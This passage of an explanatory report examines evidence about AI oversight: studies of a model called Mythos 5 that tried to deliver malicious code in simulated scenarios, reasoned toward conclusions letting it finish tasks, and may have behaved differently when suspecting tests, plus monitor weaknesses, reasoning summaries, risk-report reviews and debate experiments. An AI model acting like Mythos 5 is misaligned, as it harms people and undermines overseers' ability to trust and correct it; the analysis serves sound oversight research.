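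The two results come from separate runs, so they don't show that the model lied. A model in the middle of a long task may never consider the question the researchers asked. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's training in good conduct may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they didn't have enough information about the training to check.

The wording of the question mattered too. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause real harm. Only three showed a clear gap between answers and behavior when the question was just whether the maintainer was real. In separate simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). When asked afterwards what the test was for, it identified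 that purpose 45% of the time. An overseer who reads "the model recognized that it was being tested" needs to know whether the model said this unprompted or in answer to a question.

Mythos 5's reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated were also poor. For example, it took the project's CLAUDE.md file, which gives instructions to AI coding assistants, as a sign that the maintainer was an AI. But human programmers who use such assistants have these files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they compared. Every such argument they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Honest mistakes would probably have supported the opposite conclusion at least occasionally, so the researchers think the model was reasoning toward whatever conclusion let it finish the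 task.

This can mislead a second model that relies on the first one's account. In an earlier incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic's after-the-fact transcript monitor would probably not have flagged the behavior, because the model's reasoning seemed to justify it. The monitoring note in the log-file case has the same weakness. A monitor that judged the actions before reading the agent's reasoning could at least report to the overseer which facts looked bad without that explanation.

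### Two investigations of one incident

Anthropic and AISI both published analyses of the incident on October 23, and both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. They ran separate analyses but used the same transcripts and discussed their findings as they worked. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two teams that had never been in contact.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a dispute over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realized they were being evaluated. AISI found that, across 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and another new Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, in none. It also found that the newer models were much more likely to suspect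 a test of their alignment, which makes the dispute hard to settle. An overseer should take into account that Anthropic trained these models and benefits if training is the explanation.

AISI also had an interest, because it ran the test that went wrong. Its investigators acknowledge that securing the test environment was essential and say they left that subject to other reports. A reader who saw only the alignment investigation might put too much of the blame on the model.

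Another Anthropic model, Opus 5, also helped produce the evidence. It ran the simulated scenarios and was one of the eight models tested in them. Opus 5 might have written situations that suited or exposed related models in ways that a different model would not have. Repeating the test with another company's model running the scenarios would be a simple way to check this.

### Summaries of a model's reasoning

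Many models write out their reasoning before they act or answer. Companies often show outsiders only a summary of this text, usually written by another model. Järviniemi and colleagues had the full text for every model they analyzed.

Just after noting that a real user was active in a public discussion, Mythos 5 considered posting a hidden instruction there and wrote that "it's public GitHub, careful — but this is presumably staged". A summary might read "The model determined that the discussion was part of the exercise and posted an instruction." That would present the model's guess as a finding and omit the warning that came before it, so an overseer investigating recklessness would lose the best evidence of it.

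A summarizer that assumes the agent is careful might make the opposite error, adding "after weighing the risks" to its summary of a transcript in which the agent never mentioned any. In the recreated incident, models explicitly considered harm to real people in 11% to 57% of attacks, depending on the model.

To test a company's reasoning summaries, somebody has to compare them with the originals, as Anthropic's raters did for transcripts. To assess provenance as well as accuracy and completeness, the raters should check whether a summary preserves doubts, keeps the order of events, and shows which statements the model verified and which it assumed. Outsiders usually can't do this because they don't have the originals. A developer that publishes scores from these checks is grading its own summaries, so letting an outside group draw the sample would help.

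Even a perfect summary would be only as good as the reasoning text it summarizes. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that both the reasoning and the answers to questions come from the model under investigation, and that it is unclear how to verify them. They also say they could not have understood the incident without the reasoning. An overseer can treat the reasoning as a historian treats a diary, as valuable evidence of what the author had in mind at the time but weaker evidence of why the author acted.

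### What outside readers can check

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) draws on tests, monitoring and past experience to argue that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models is low. It includes a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". A favorable review from a model that the report assesses shouldn't count as a second opinion, though Claude may well have caught mistakes in the report.

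Anthropic also gave METR an internal version of the report with material that the public can't see. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's conclusions. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

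Two careful readers could have reached different views of the monitoring because one had seen more examples, and the public reader had no way to correct for this. A notice that material is missing doesn't show whether that material would make the monitoring look better or worse. Companies may have good reasons for withholding it, since examples of what a monitor missed could help somebody get past the monitor. METR's review at least gives the public the direction of the difference, which is a useful source cue even without the examples.

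The public still has to trust METR's account, so the terms of the review matter. Jurkovic and colleagues state that they worked only from the internal report, that Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, and that it made no redactions. They made small changes after Anthropic's comments but did not change their conclusions. A company with a veto can stop an unfavorable review from appearing, so readers should discount a favorable one somewhat. The review's criticism of the monitoring deserves more weight because Anthropic could have blocked it and didn't.

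METR's later work had different terms. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. According to a Japanese article on METR's access (Akinai, 2026), Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis these staff publish. Anthropic could still redact non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, but METR could disclose that a redaction had occurred and whether any finding depended on it. The review agreed that the mid-July models posed low catastrophic risks, but found it plausible that these models had crossed an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research.

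Part of the November review concerned a single sentence in the public report. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

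The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate. But readers could take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3 or 1.9, and could not learn from it how close to 2 or how uncertain the estimate was. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. That wording would have been no longer and would apparently have revealed nothing secret beyond the estimate itself.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers an earlier report from February 2026, also marks where its conclusions rest on non-public evidence. METR did not think the February report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low, and the markings let readers see which parts of that criticism they could confirm for themselves.

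### A figure from a company's own models

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Claude models rated how much of the work Claude had led, and Anthropic based its estimate on those ratings.

The raters may have given Claude too much credit, but the February figure is a partial check. It was below 1%, which could not have happened if the same rater, using the same rules, often labeled human-led work as Claude-led. The rise is therefore probably real if the method stayed the same. The August level is less certain, because people and Claude may have shared the work on many more projects by then, and who led those projects is a matter of judgment. To check the August level, people could rate a sample of those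 projects without seeing the model's ratings.

The figure was soon repeated without this information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces Nathan Calvin's list of criticisms of the company, which includes "Claude now ‘leads’ 26% of AI development tasks." The quotation marks around "leads" hint at some doubt about the word, but the item doesn't mention the model raters, the human supervision or that the work was Anthropic's own. Readers may also trust the number more because it comes from a critic, who has no reason to flatter the company, even though the critic was repeating the company's estimate.

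### Debate with checked quotations

An overseer who can't read the whole file could have two advocates argue over it and quote from it. Researchers have tested this with software that checks that each quotation appears in the source.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which judges answered hard questions about short stories they had not read. The judges saw only arguments and short quotations from the story. In a debate, one person argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single person argued for one answer, which was right half the time. Judges chose correctly 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies.

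Khan, Hughes and colleagues had language models debate the answers to questions about a story in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges who followed a debate were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. For weaker models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) later tested more kinds of question, with models in all the roles, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate again beat consultancy when the consultant's side was assigned at random. It also beat letting the judge answer directly when the questions were about a text that only the debaters could read, but on other tasks this comparison gave mixed results. All of these models are now old, and stronger debaters might do better or might be better at misleading the judge.

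A quotation check doesn't prevent selective quotation. Michael and colleagues attributed 52% of the errors in consultancy to consultants keeping the relevant evidence from the judge. Withholding evidence is harder in a debate because an opponent can quote what the other side left out. In the log-file case, one debater could quote "Result: routine cleanup" from the monitoring note, and the software would confirm that the quotation was accurate. The other could then quote "Input: agent's statement only" from the same note.

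This depends on the opponent noticing the sentence and having room to use it. In human debates, 46% of errors came from mistakes by the debater arguing for the right answer. The opponent also can't quote some of the most important points because no text states them, such as the fact that nobody has checked the agent's earlier explanations.

The experiments also didn't test the hardest part of judging a case file, which is deciding whether to believe a source. The answers were in the story, so a judge could usually rely on a quotation once the software had confirmed it and the context was clear. In a case file, a genuine quotation may come from a witness who is wrong or has an interest in the outcome. The software would confirm the quotation "I was freeing disk space" even if the statement was false. A better check would also show the judge who wrote each quotation and what it was based on.
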